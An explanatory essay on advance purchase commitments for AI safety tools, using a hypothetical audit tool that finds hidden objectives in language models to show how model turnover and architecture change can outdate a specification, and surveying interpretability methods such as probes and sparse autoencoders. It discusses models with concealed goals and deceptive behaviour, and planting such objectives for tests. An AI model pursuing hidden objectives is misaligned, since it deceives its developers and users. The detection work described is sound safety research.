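# Keeping the specification of a future AI safety tool valid as AI models change

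## What an advance purchase commitment is and how new AI models can outdate it

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets requirements the buyer sets out in writing beforehand. Governments and charities make such promises where companies would otherwise have little reason to develop something useful. The usual example is a vaccine for a disease that kills mainly in countries too poor to pay for one. Several policy writers have since proposed the same arrangement for AI safety tools, meaning software or hardware that helps people inspect, control or secure AI systems. But AI developers replace their models often, so a buyer who signs today has to specify a tool for models that have not been built yet.

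### The promise, the specification, the test and the payment

The buyer first signs a binding contract promising a sum of money or a guaranteed price. The promise comes with a specification, the written requirements that a product must meet before the buyer pays. Companies then develop the product at their own expense. When a company thinks it has succeeded, testers check its product against the specification, and the buyer pays if the product passes. If no product passes, the buyer keeps its money.

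The Center for Global Development, a think tank, calls this pull funding and contrasts it with push funding, such as research grants, which pays for the work whether or not it leads to a product. A buyer using pull funding doesn't have to guess which laboratory will succeed, as a grant-maker does, but it does have to define success. Under an advance market commitment, it has to do so years ahead.

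An advance purchase commitment has to be binding because, once a company has spent its development money, a few large buyers, usually governments, can bargain the price down so far that sales never cover the cost of development. A company that foresees this will not start. A contract with a fixed price prevents this, but a buyer who could change the requirements at will could still avoid paying by raising them. Sellers therefore want a specification that is hard to change, and such a specification goes out of date.

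The closest precedent is the commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that Gavi, the international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, describes as the leading vaccine-preventable cause of death among young children. Donors pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, according to *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, and the contract documents followed in 2009. The World Bank held the donors' payments, while UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, invited offers from manufacturers and signed the supply agreements. A manufacturer that joined had to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of a target of 200 million doses a year. In Gavi's example, a firm that offers 50 million doses, or 25% of the target, is entitled to $375 million. It collects this as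 an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of its doses, so it earns up to $7 on each of those and up to $3.50 on each of the rest. The World Health Organization wrote the specification, which vaccine buyers call a target product profile, as a table of minimum acceptable characteristics such as efficacy, safety, dose schedule and packaging. It included a rule on which strains a vaccine had to cover, and an independent committee judged whether each vaccine met the profile.

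### The AI terms a specification depends on

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. A language model is an AI model that reads and produces text. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Its architecture is the design that sets which operations the model performs, in what order, and how each part passes its results to the next. Engineers choose the architecture before training starts. A developer's new main model, or model generation, has new weights and may also have a new architecture.

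An interpretability tool examines a model's internal computations to find out what the model represents or intends. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares such a tool to an MRI scan because it gives an observer a readable image of hidden processes. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or abilities, such as a secret memorised from its training data, and ideally nothing else. FAS reports that current methods tend to degrade the model's performance on other things.

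Both techniques act on the numbers inside one particular trained model, and that model's successor will hold different numbers.

### An example with figures

Suppose a buyer promises $100 million for an audit tool, due in three years, that finds hidden objectives in language models. Hidden objectives are goals a model pursues without disclosing them to its users or developer. The tool would cost the seller $40 million to develop, with a 60% chance of technical success.

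This example ignores interest, rival sellers and income from other customers, and assumes that the seller spends the whole $40 million before it learns whether the tool works. If the buyer is certain to pay for a working tool, the seller's expected revenue is 0.6 × $100 million, or $60 million. Its expected profit is then $20 million, which makes the project a reasonable but not generous bet.

Let *p* be the probability that the buyer pays, given that the seller has built something that works. The expected profit in millions is then 60*p* − 40, which is zero when *p* is two thirds. A seller who sees more than one chance in three that a working tool will fail the specification would therefore expect to lose money by starting. Real companies want some reward for risk, so they would drop out before *p* fell that low. The two-thirds threshold depends on the invented figures, but any commitment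 has a threshold, and doubts about whether the specification will still make sense at delivery lower sellers' estimates of *p* towards it.

### Paying for a tool that has stopped working

In the example, the buyer must define "finds hidden objectives". It might choose a model that is widely used at the time, have testers plant ten hidden objectives in copies of it, and require the tool to find at least eight. This requirement is clear and checkable, and a sensible seller would build its tool around the named model, perhaps by compiling a dictionary of that model's internal features, which links patterns of activity inside the model to concepts people can understand.

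Three years later the tool finds nine of the ten. By then, the companies whose models the buyer worries about have moved to a new architecture that the dictionary does not apply to. The seller has done nothing wrong, and the contract obliges the buyer to pay $100 million for a tool that can audit a model hardly anyone still runs. A greater loss may follow if the buyer takes the pass as evidence about current models and so trusts audits that detect nothing.

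New models can also outdate the commitment less noticeably, through the test it relies on. Suppose the specification requires a certain score on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, when a model runs with the tool attached. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), a law professor's essay on rewarding safe AI, cites studies that found that safety benchmarks correlate heavily with general capability, so ordinary progress in capability can look like progress in safety. A model released in the third year might then reach the required score with or without the tool, and the buyer would be paying for an improvement the tool didn't cause.

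This can happen even if sellers aren't cynical. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favour of large prizes, argues that the people attracted by the money will concentrate on "whatever we specify", so choosing the target is the delicate part. A company with $40 million at stake will study the wording closely and follow it even where it differs from the purpose.

### Refusing a tool that would have worked

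The opposite mistake is to write the requirements around the method that looked promising when the buyer signed. Suppose the specification in the example requires the tool to identify the internal features that represent a hidden objective. A seller tries this but finds that each new model generation breaks its work, so it instead builds a tool that asks a model thousands of slightly altered questions and infers the objective from the pattern of answers. Because this tool doesn't examine the model's internals, it works on every model the testers try, but it fails the specification because it identifies no internal features. The buyer keeps its $100 million but doesn't get the tool it wanted, and the seller loses $40 million.

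*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing on how Britain could build an AI assurance industry, counts software as an interpretability tool whether it examines the model's internals or only tracks how changes in the input affect the output. Many researchers would use the term only for software that examines the internals. If a contract requires "an interpretability tool" without defining the term, whoever judges the product has to decide whether a seller whose software only tracks inputs and outputs gets paid.

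If sellers expect that the buyer might wrongly refuse to pay, the buyer must promise a larger prize or attract no sellers, even though it spends nothing when it refuses. In the example, if sellers put the chance of payment for a working tool at one half, their expected profit is $30 million − $40 million, a loss of $10 million, and nobody starts. For sellers to break even, the buyer would have to raise the promise from $100 million to about $133 million, because 0.6 × 0.5 × 133 is roughly 40.

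Loosening the wording would not remove the danger either. If the tool only had to be "useful on current models", the question-asking tool would qualify and the obsolete dictionary would not, but no seller could know three years ahead what a judge would count as useful. That uncertainty also lowers *p*.

### What existing proposals say about specifications

Austin announced an essay contest on the subject for the funding platform Manifund in April 2026. In *Manifund Essay Prize*, Austin (2026) expected a steep rise in the money available to donors in the effective altruism movement, who provide much of the funding for AI safety, partly because of share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI and partly because of OpenAI's new foundation. Buyers who can promise $100 million may therefore appear. The published proposals are recommendations to governments and donors, and their discussion of specifications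 is mostly about whether a buyer can write one at all.

Kraprayoon (2025) and Oscar Delaney are more confident about advance commitments for hardware than for tools that examine models. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon recommends that the US government use advance market commitments in research areas where "clear, well-defined technical milestones are achievable", such as a secure computing environment for training large AI models. Delaney reaches a similar view from the donor's side in *AI safety prizes*, which ranks compute verification (ways to check what AI chips are doing) as the most promising category because a funder can describe in technical detail what it needs. Delaney suggests that such a prize could take the form of an advance commitment to buy a set number of devices that would restrict a data centre to running finished models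 (inference) and prevent it from training new ones.

A tester can check whether such a device blocks training without knowing much about any particular model's internals, so a new model generation does less to invalidate the test. New chips or training methods could still defeat a device that passed, but the buyer has fewer changes to predict.

The audit tool in the example is one of the harder cases. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify in enough detail what a solution to the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would look like. The essay suggests replacing the technical specification with judgement, for instance by offering a very large prize that pays out only when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees that someone has solved the problem. This removes the risk of an obsolete requirement, though the seller must guess what the panel will decide. That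 uncertainty may be tolerable for a prize of billions, but it is a poor basis for borrowing $40 million.

FAS is more hopeful about interpretability, and lists advance market commitments among the ways the US government could fund it, alongside grants, tax credits and schemes in which a public agency is the first customer. But the same memo describes standard metrics and benchmarks for interpretability as "potentially premature". These positions are in tension, because a purchase commitment needs an agreed measure of success when the buyer signs.

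Some existing work suggests how to write a requirement that specifies less about method. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, who wanted the British government to put £50 million into pull mechanisms, give the example of a £10 million prize for techniques that would let a developer prove facts about a model, such as which safeguards it was built with, without revealing private data. The prize specifies a result, and any technique may compete. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, runs a research competition in which one group of teams must use interpretability tools to expose deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. This is very close to the test that the hypothetical buyer needs, although it pays for research and promises no purchase. Hiding the deceptive behaviour stops a team from tailoring its tool to it, but the team can still tailor the tool to the models in the test.

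To keep requirements current, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways recommend frequent reviews of mandatory AI standards, with a published three-year roadmap so that firms have time to adjust. Arbel proposes tax credits for customers who buy certified AI services, starting with common-sense criteria and updating them every six or twelve months. Frequent updates suit a tax credit because a company earns it as it sells, so when the criteria change, the company loses at most its future credits. They suit the audit tool much less well, because a seller with a three-year project would face up to five revisions after spending its money and before receiving its only payment on delivery.

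Another answer is to shorten the wait. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried this in 2024 when it asked outsiders to build evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. According to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*, successful applicants would first build a pilot over a few weeks, and Anthropic would then either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. Models change little in a few weeks, and the buyer sees something working before it promises anything. But a letter of intent does not usually oblige anyone to buy, and the offer came only after the pilot. Those terms can suit a small team with an idea for a test, but probably not a company that must spend $40 million before it has anything to show.

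## Estimate how far AI models will change before delivery

A buyer who cannot shorten the wait for delivery to a few weeks has to estimate how much AI models will change in that time. For the audit tool in the example, the wait is three years. The estimate depends on which kind of change the buyer counts. The best-performing model changes every couple of months, but developers keep a typical model on sale for a year or two and have used the same basic design since 2017.

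### How long a model stays in front

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines language models' test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for just over three months.

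At that pace, the lead would change about 22 times between signing and delivery. This is a problem only if the specification requires the tool to work "on the leading model", because that requirement would refer to a different model every seven weeks, perhaps even during testing. Otherwise the count is little help in judging whether a tool still works, because a model can take the lead by scoring slightly more than a rival with almost the same design.

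Version numbers can change even faster. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support dates. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a 29 October update that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users. An audit tool that infers a model's objectives from its answers could give different results before and after such an update.

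### How long a model stays available

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eleven retired Claude models with dates in their names, from February 2024 to September 2025. Measured from those dates, which are close to the release dates, the models stayed in service for 12 to 25 months, with a median of 14. If a seller had fitted a dictionary of internal features to any of these models at its release, Anthropic would have retired the model well before a three-year contract ended.

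Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving their weights, and it sometimes keeps a model available after retirement. For example, it retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it open to paying users of its website, and to developers on request.

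OpenAI withdraws a model from its own products and from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, at different times. For example, it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding product Codex on 14 October, about six months later. OpenAI announced this in September, as Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported, and OpenAI's release note of 14 October, which Releasebot reproduces, confirms it. API customers kept the model, and by 18 November OpenAI had set no date for its API shutdown.

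The dates for other OpenAI models show similar gaps:

| Model | Date in the model's name | Leaves ChatGPT | API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 (latest version) | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 |

GPT-5.1 lasted four months in ChatGPT and will have lasted nearly 17 in the API. OpenAI normally gives API customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, three for a specialised variant and as little as two weeks for a preview. ChatGPT users may be less aware of a withdrawal, because OpenAI moves their conversations to another model. For example, when it withdrew GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), and four months later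 OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5.

A developer can also make a test impossible while still selling its models. The test in the example requires planting hidden objectives in copies of a model, usually by fine-tuning (training the finished model a little further). OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new jobs on 6 January 2027. Tools that only send questions to a model face a similar risk. In the API version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the settings that control how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. A tool that raised the randomness to collect varied answers would now get an error message, even if the model's architecture had not changed.

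Retirement dates matter less for open-weight models because testers can download the weights and keep a copy. They can also examine the models' internals, which an ordinary API does not expose. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The difference in score was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

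### How fast the design changes

Most large language models are based on the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Several later developments affect safety tools.

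A mixture-of-experts model divides the feed-forward step into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, are also mixture-of-experts models. An interpretability tool that monitors only some experts can miss a concept that is processed in others, and an unlearning method that alters one expert may leave the same knowledge in another.

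OpenAI's o1 made long reasoning before an answer a selling point in September 2024. The model writes out its working, which is often much longer than the answer. Such reasoning was routine by 2026, when ChatGPT users could choose how much of it a model did. In October OpenAI let GPT-6 start answering while it was still thinking, and gave GPT-6 Pro several agents that work in parallel on parts of one task. A tool built to examine a single answer may now have to cover thousands of tokens of working and the exchanges between agents, because a hidden objective could show up in any of them.

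State-space layers replace attention with a running summary that the model updates token by token, so processing long texts takes less compute. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, two open-weight families from late 2025, include models that mix these layers with attention layers. A tool that traces which earlier tokens the attention step drew on does not work on the state-space layers.

In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a small experimental model to reason by feeding its internal state back into itself without writing words. A tool that reads a model's written reasoning would have nothing to read in such a model. Developers of closed models disclose little about their architectures, so an outside buyer might not learn that a product had changed in this way.

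These developments still leave much of the 2017 design in place. Mixture-of-experts models keep attention and change only the feed-forward step. Long reasoning comes mostly from additional training and needs no new kind of layer. Hybrids keep some attention layers and still pass a running set of numbers from one layer to the next. A method that reads those numbers can therefore get them from all of these models.

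Developers also release new version numbers more often than they retrain from scratch. The April 2026 release was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, which developers then train further into products. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so by that account OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 during 14 months in which it did not fully retrain its base. A buyer who counted version numbers would therefore overestimate the change, though whether a tool still works after further training on the same base, or after a move to a new one, has to be tested.

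### What the estimate does to the audit tool

A buyer can summarise all this as a half-life *h*, the number of months it takes for the chance that a tool still applies to fall by half. The chance after 36 months is 0.5^(36/*h*). With a half-life of 12 months, the chance halves three times, to 12.5%.

Suppose the seller designs its tool for the models on sale at signing and never adapts it, and the buyer pays only if the tool works on the models in use at delivery. Then *p*, the seller's probability of being paid for a tool that works as designed, is the chance that the tool still applies at delivery. The other figures follow from the earlier profit formula, 60*p* − 40.

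| Half-life | Chance the tool still applies after 36 months | Seller's expected profit | Promise needed for the seller to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.5% | −$32.5 million | $533 million |
| 24 months | 35% | −$18.8 million | $189 million |
| 36 months | 50% | −$10 million | $133 million |
| 61.5 months | 67% | $0 | $100 million |

At the promised $100 million, the project is worth starting for the seller only if the tool's half-life is more than five years. Judging by the retirements of Claude models, a tool tied to one model would fall far short of that.

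A seller that keeps adapting its tool is much better off, because only changes to AI models after the last adaptation can make the tool outdated. If the seller can refit the tool six months before delivery, the chance that it still applies at delivery is 71% with a half-life of 12 months and 84% with a half-life of 24 months. Both figures exceed the two-thirds threshold, though they ignore the cost of refitting. A buyer therefore needs separate half-lives for the per-model component (the part a seller fits to one model) and for the method of producing it.

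The buyer also needs the tool to keep working after delivery. With a constant half-life of 12 months, a tool that works on delivery day has a 50% chance of still working a year later and will last about 17 months on average.

### How a buyer would estimate the half-life

The buyer first has to define "still applies", for instance as finding eight of ten planted objectives on a new model after at most two weeks of refitting. It could then back-test older tools of the same kind by trying each on successive later models and recording when it first fails. The tools' half-life is roughly 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the total months of working life observed, divided by the number of failures. Tools that still work when the back-test ends add to the months but not to the failures.

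Suppose the buyer follows ten tools for 30 months. Six fail, after 6, 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 months, and four are still working at the end. Six failures in 216 months of combined working life give a half-life of about 25 months. But six failures are very little evidence, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 68 months. The chance of surviving a three-year contract could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 69%. For a seller, the example would be just worthwhile at 69% and hopeless at 11%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the failures as independent and a single new model can break several tools at once.

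If nobody has run such tests, a buyer can use the retirement dates instead for tools tied to one model. For methods that a seller can refit to new models, the buyer has to rely on the much sparser record of architecture changes.

### Why a constant rate is a poor model

The half-life formula assumes that a working tool is as likely to fail in its thirtieth month as in its first. The Claude retirements do not fit that assumption. With the observed median of 14 months as the half-life, the formula predicts that 55% of models would last a year and 17% would last three. All 11 lasted at least a year, and none reached 26 months. The formula therefore underestimates survival over short contracts and overestimates it over long ones. Retirements also come in batches. For example, OpenAI scheduled the API shutdown of o3 and the main GPT-5 models for the same day in December 2026.

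Changes in architecture come even less evenly. Little may happen for years, and then one successful product leads every large developer to copy its approach, as happened with long reasoning after o1. For a method that a seller can refit, the buyer might do better to ask directly about sudden changes like this, or jumps. If *s* is the chance that the method survives the ordinary replacement of models, *j* the chance of a jump before delivery, and *f* the chance that a jump breaks the method, then the chance that the tool still applies is *s*(1 − *jf*). If *s* is 90% and *f* is 75%, the seller in the example breaks even when *j* is about 35%.

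History doesn't settle whether the chance of a jump in the next three years is above or below 35%. If a buyer counts only long reasoning as a jump, there has been one in the nine years since 2017, which implies about a 28% chance of at least one more within three years. Counting the spread of mixture-of-experts models as well makes two, and the chance rises to about 49%. Whether to count them depends on the tool, because they change the feed-forward step, which matters to software that reads a model's internals but hardly at all to software that only asks the model questions.

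Jumps also weaken the case for relying on several sellers. Suppose three sellers each have a working tool with a 35% chance of still applying at delivery. If the tools fail independently, the chance that at least one still applies is 73%. If all three use the same method and one jump would break them all, that chance is 35%. Adding one seller with a different method would then help the buyer more than adding more sellers with the same method.

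## Check whether an interpretability tool carries over to a new model

A buyer has to know which parts of a tool are specific to one model and which belong to its method to estimate a separate half-life for each. This division varies widely between interpretability tools. A seller can refit some tools on an ordinary computer, while others need a data centre.

The methods below all work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. Most of them read the residual stream, the running set of numbers that passes from one layer to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes it as a shared memory, because each layer adds to it without overwriting it. At each layer, the residual stream holds *n* numbers for each token, and the developer chooses *n* when designing the model. In Pythia-160M, a small research model,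 *n* is 768.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one for deception, a seller would gather texts in which a model deceives someone and texts in which it doesn't, and record the model's activation *x* at one layer for each text. The seller would then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*x* + *b* is positive for the deceptive texts and negative for the others.

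The per-model component is *w* and *b*, only *n* + 1 numbers for each concept. They normally don't work on a new model, because training arranges the model's *n* numbers differently each time and *n* itself may change. The seller can reuse the labelled texts unless they are the old model's own answers, in which case it may need new examples from the new model. Collecting and labelling those is likely to take longer than fitting *w* and *b*.

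A probe finds only what its builder thought to label, which is a problem when the buyer is looking for hidden objectives. Sawant and Krejčí also point out that a probe can show what information a layer contains without showing how the model uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled concepts. It learns a dictionary of features from activations alone, and it is the usual way to build the kind of dictionary that the seller in the example compiled. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the version that Google DeepMind trained. With simpler letters for the matrices, it is:

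f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

- *x* is the activation, a list of *n* numbers.
- *f* is a list of *M* feature strengths, where *M* is much larger than *n*.
- *E* and *b* are the weights and constants that turn the activation into feature strengths.
- σ sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which training also adjusts.
- *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *x*, and *D* and *c* are the weights and constants that produce it from *f*. Each column of *D* is the direction that represents one feature.
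- ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction.
- ‖f‖₀ is the number of features with a strength above zero.
- λ sets how much each active feature adds to the loss.

Training adjusts the weights, constants and thresholds to minimise the loss. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and few of them would be interpretable. The penalty on each active feature makes the autoencoder describe an activation with only a few features. Some autoencoders instead penalise the sum of the feature strengths, which is easier to optimise.

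The tool's trained parameters are specific to one layer of one model. So are the feature labels, which sellers usually get by showing another language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Feature 5,000 in a new model's dictionary is unrelated to feature 5,000 in the old one. The seller can still reuse its training code, settings and collection of texts.

### Circuit tracing

A dictionary shows only which features are active. Circuit tracing is meant to show how one feature leads to another. The seller trains transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a layer's feed-forward step from its input. The transcoders then replace the feed-forward steps. If the software also holds the attention pattern fixed for one prompt, it can calculate each feature's direct effect on a later one by simple multiplication and addition. The software can then draw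 a graph of the features that led to the next word and remove those that contributed little. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" combine into one for a discussion of basketball.

A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature in one layer contribute to the feed-forward output of every later layer, which gives smaller graphs. However, because it connects every pair of layers, its number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). A transcoder for a model with twice as many layers therefore needs about four times as many weights.

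For each model, a circuit-tracing tool therefore needs transcoders for every layer, whereas a probe or an autoencoder can be trained on a single layer. Circuit tracing also assumes more about the model's design, because it needs an attention pattern to hold fixed and a feed-forward step to replace.

### An AI agent that searches stored activations

Some newer tools avoid training. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ran about 3,900 documents through a model and stored 26 million activations from one layer, each with the text around it. They then gave an AI agent an activation to explain, but not the text that produced it. The agent searched for the most similar stored activations, read their texts and guessed a common theme. It built a direction for that theme, subtracted it from the activation and searched again with what was left.

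The test used Google's Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model with nine billion weights. The agent's lists scored 1.9 times as high as a sparse autoencoder on coverage of a passage's main concepts, and 1.6 times as high as a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The agent also did better than both at drawing out information hidden in fine-tuned models, which is close to what the hypothetical buyer wants. Another language model judged the coverage, and the results come from one model at or near one layer, so they are weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere.

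A seller would have to collect the stored activations again for every model and layer. That requires far less data than training a dictionary, since Lieberum and colleagues trained each of theirs on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Balasubramanian and Feizi could also extend their collection easily. Their agent did badly on summaries of bills in Congress because the collection held few legal documents, and its performance recovered when they added some. A dictionary with the same gap would have needed more training.

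### Pruned copies and fine-tuned versions

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for instance by pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the attention and feed-forward steps of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They compared autoencoders trained on the original models with autoencoders trained from scratch on the pruned models.

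One measure used by Gupte and colleagues replaces the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and scores how well the model's predictions are preserved, with 1 as a perfect score. For the attention output in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the original autoencoder scored 0.852 and the retrained one 0.824, so retraining did not improve the score. Across all their measures, however, they report a slight loss from keeping the original. They also pruned the autoencoder itself, which scored 0.821 after losing a quarter of its weights and 0.775 after losing half.

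Lowering numerical precision, another common way to save computing resources, did little harm either. Lieberum and colleagues found a negligible difference when they ran both Gemma 2 and its autoencoders with 16 bits per number instead of 32, though developers often use only 8 or 4.

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B still work on its fine-tuned chat version. They had the chat version write 1,024 responses and reconstructed its activations with two sets of autoencoders, one trained on each version. The base model's set harmed the chat version's predictions only slightly more than the chat version's own set did, though it reproduced the activations less accurately by one measure. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next word.

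If they are right, an old dictionary could miss what the buyer wants to find. A hidden objective that came from fine-tuning might be one of those few new features, and a test that measures only how well a dictionary preserves predictions would hardly detect that it was missing. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues continued training the base models' autoencoders on conversations. This takes less compute than training new ones from scratch, and an audit tool would need at least that much refitting for each fine-tuned version.

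### Another model of the same design

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried to translate activations between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, pairing Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, GPT-2 Small with GPT-2 Medium, and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. For each pair, they recorded both models' activations on the same text and fitted a matrix and a constant to convert one model's activations into the other's, with a second matrix and constant for the reverse direction. When the larger model continued from the smaller one's translated activations, its prediction loss rose by 11% for GPT-2, 27% for Pythia and 39% for Gemma.

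Probes worked well after translation. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to translated activations from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M. Chen and colleagues also tested translated steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They used the vectors to change the language in which Gemma 2 answers, and these worked well for some languages and badly for others.

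Sparse autoencoders translated from the smaller model to the larger one did clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model. This is partly because a translated autoencoder can detect only as many independent directions as the smaller model has, so it misses some of what the larger model represents. The translated autoencoder was still a good starting point for training a new one. In the Pythia pair, it cut the computation needed to reach about 90% of explained variance by 30 to 50%, even counting the computation used to fit the translation. For very small dictionaries, the translation took more computation than it saved.

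The models in each pair had learned from the same data, but a developer usually trains each new generation on different data. These figures are therefore probably the best a seller can expect when moving a tool to a new generation.

### A different architecture

Mamba is a language model built from state-space layers, without attention. In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues compared it with Pythia, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. They trained separate autoencoders on each model, with 24,576 features per layer. They then ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it. These best correlations averaged 0.74.

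Wang and colleagues provided two comparisons for that number. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore reduced similarity only slightly more than retraining the same design did. But individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures, so a tool that refers to particular neurons would not carry over.

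Simple features matched best. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly responded to a single word, punctuation mark or part of a word, while more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A hidden objective would presumably be a complex feature.

Wang and colleagues also traced the circuit that continues a repeated pattern in a text. Mamba's version had much the same structure as Pythia's, except that Mamba often stores information about a word one position later, when it processes the next word. A tool built to read that information where a transformer stores it would often miss it in Mamba.

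Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim on weaker evidence in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a Pythia feature. They measured overlap as the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The highest overlap was 0.41, so even the best pair was active together on less than half of the tokens on which either was active. They counted anything above 0.35 as aligned, and chose that cut-off after seeing the range of their results. They acknowledge that the cut-offs only describe their data, and they did not measure how much overlap unrelated features would show. A buyer should give Wang and colleagues' result much more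 weight.

The comparisons indicate that the method of training an autoencoder works on a state-space model, although the old model's autoencoder does not. *WriteSAE* (2026) and similar work suggest that the method still needs some adaptation. *WriteSAE* proposes autoencoders for the recurrent state, a running summary that state-space layers keep separate from the residual stream. Steering also needed some refitting. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), researchers tuned the settings once for each state-space model on 50,000 text samples but did not have to retune them for each task.

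Most of these experiments used models with under 200 million weights, and the largest had nine billion. These results don't show how well a tool would carry over between the much larger models that a buyer is likely to worry about.

### What a new generation cost Google

Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope releases show the work needed to move a set of interpretability tools to a new model generation. The first covered Gemma 2, whose 9B and 27B versions Google released in late June 2024, and the second covered Gemma 3, which came out in March 2025.

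| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: every layer of 2B and 9B, a few layers of 27B | Gemma 3: every layer of five sizes from 270M to 27B, in base and chat versions |
| Release date | 31 July 2024 | 19 December 2025 |
| Time since the models' release | About a month | About nine months |
| Activations and other data stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
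| Weights trained | Hundreds of billions | More than a trillion |

According to Google DeepMind (2024), the first release took about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that it took over 20% of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-3. If the 15% held for a model that cost $100 million to train, one full set of dictionaries would cost $15 million, more than a third of the seller's development budget in the example. This is a rough estimate, because the proportion would vary with the number of layers and the amount of text.

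The storage figures for the second release come from Google DeepMind (2025). At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 110 petabytes would cost $2.2 million a month. Lieberum and colleagues still found storage worthwhile, because keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

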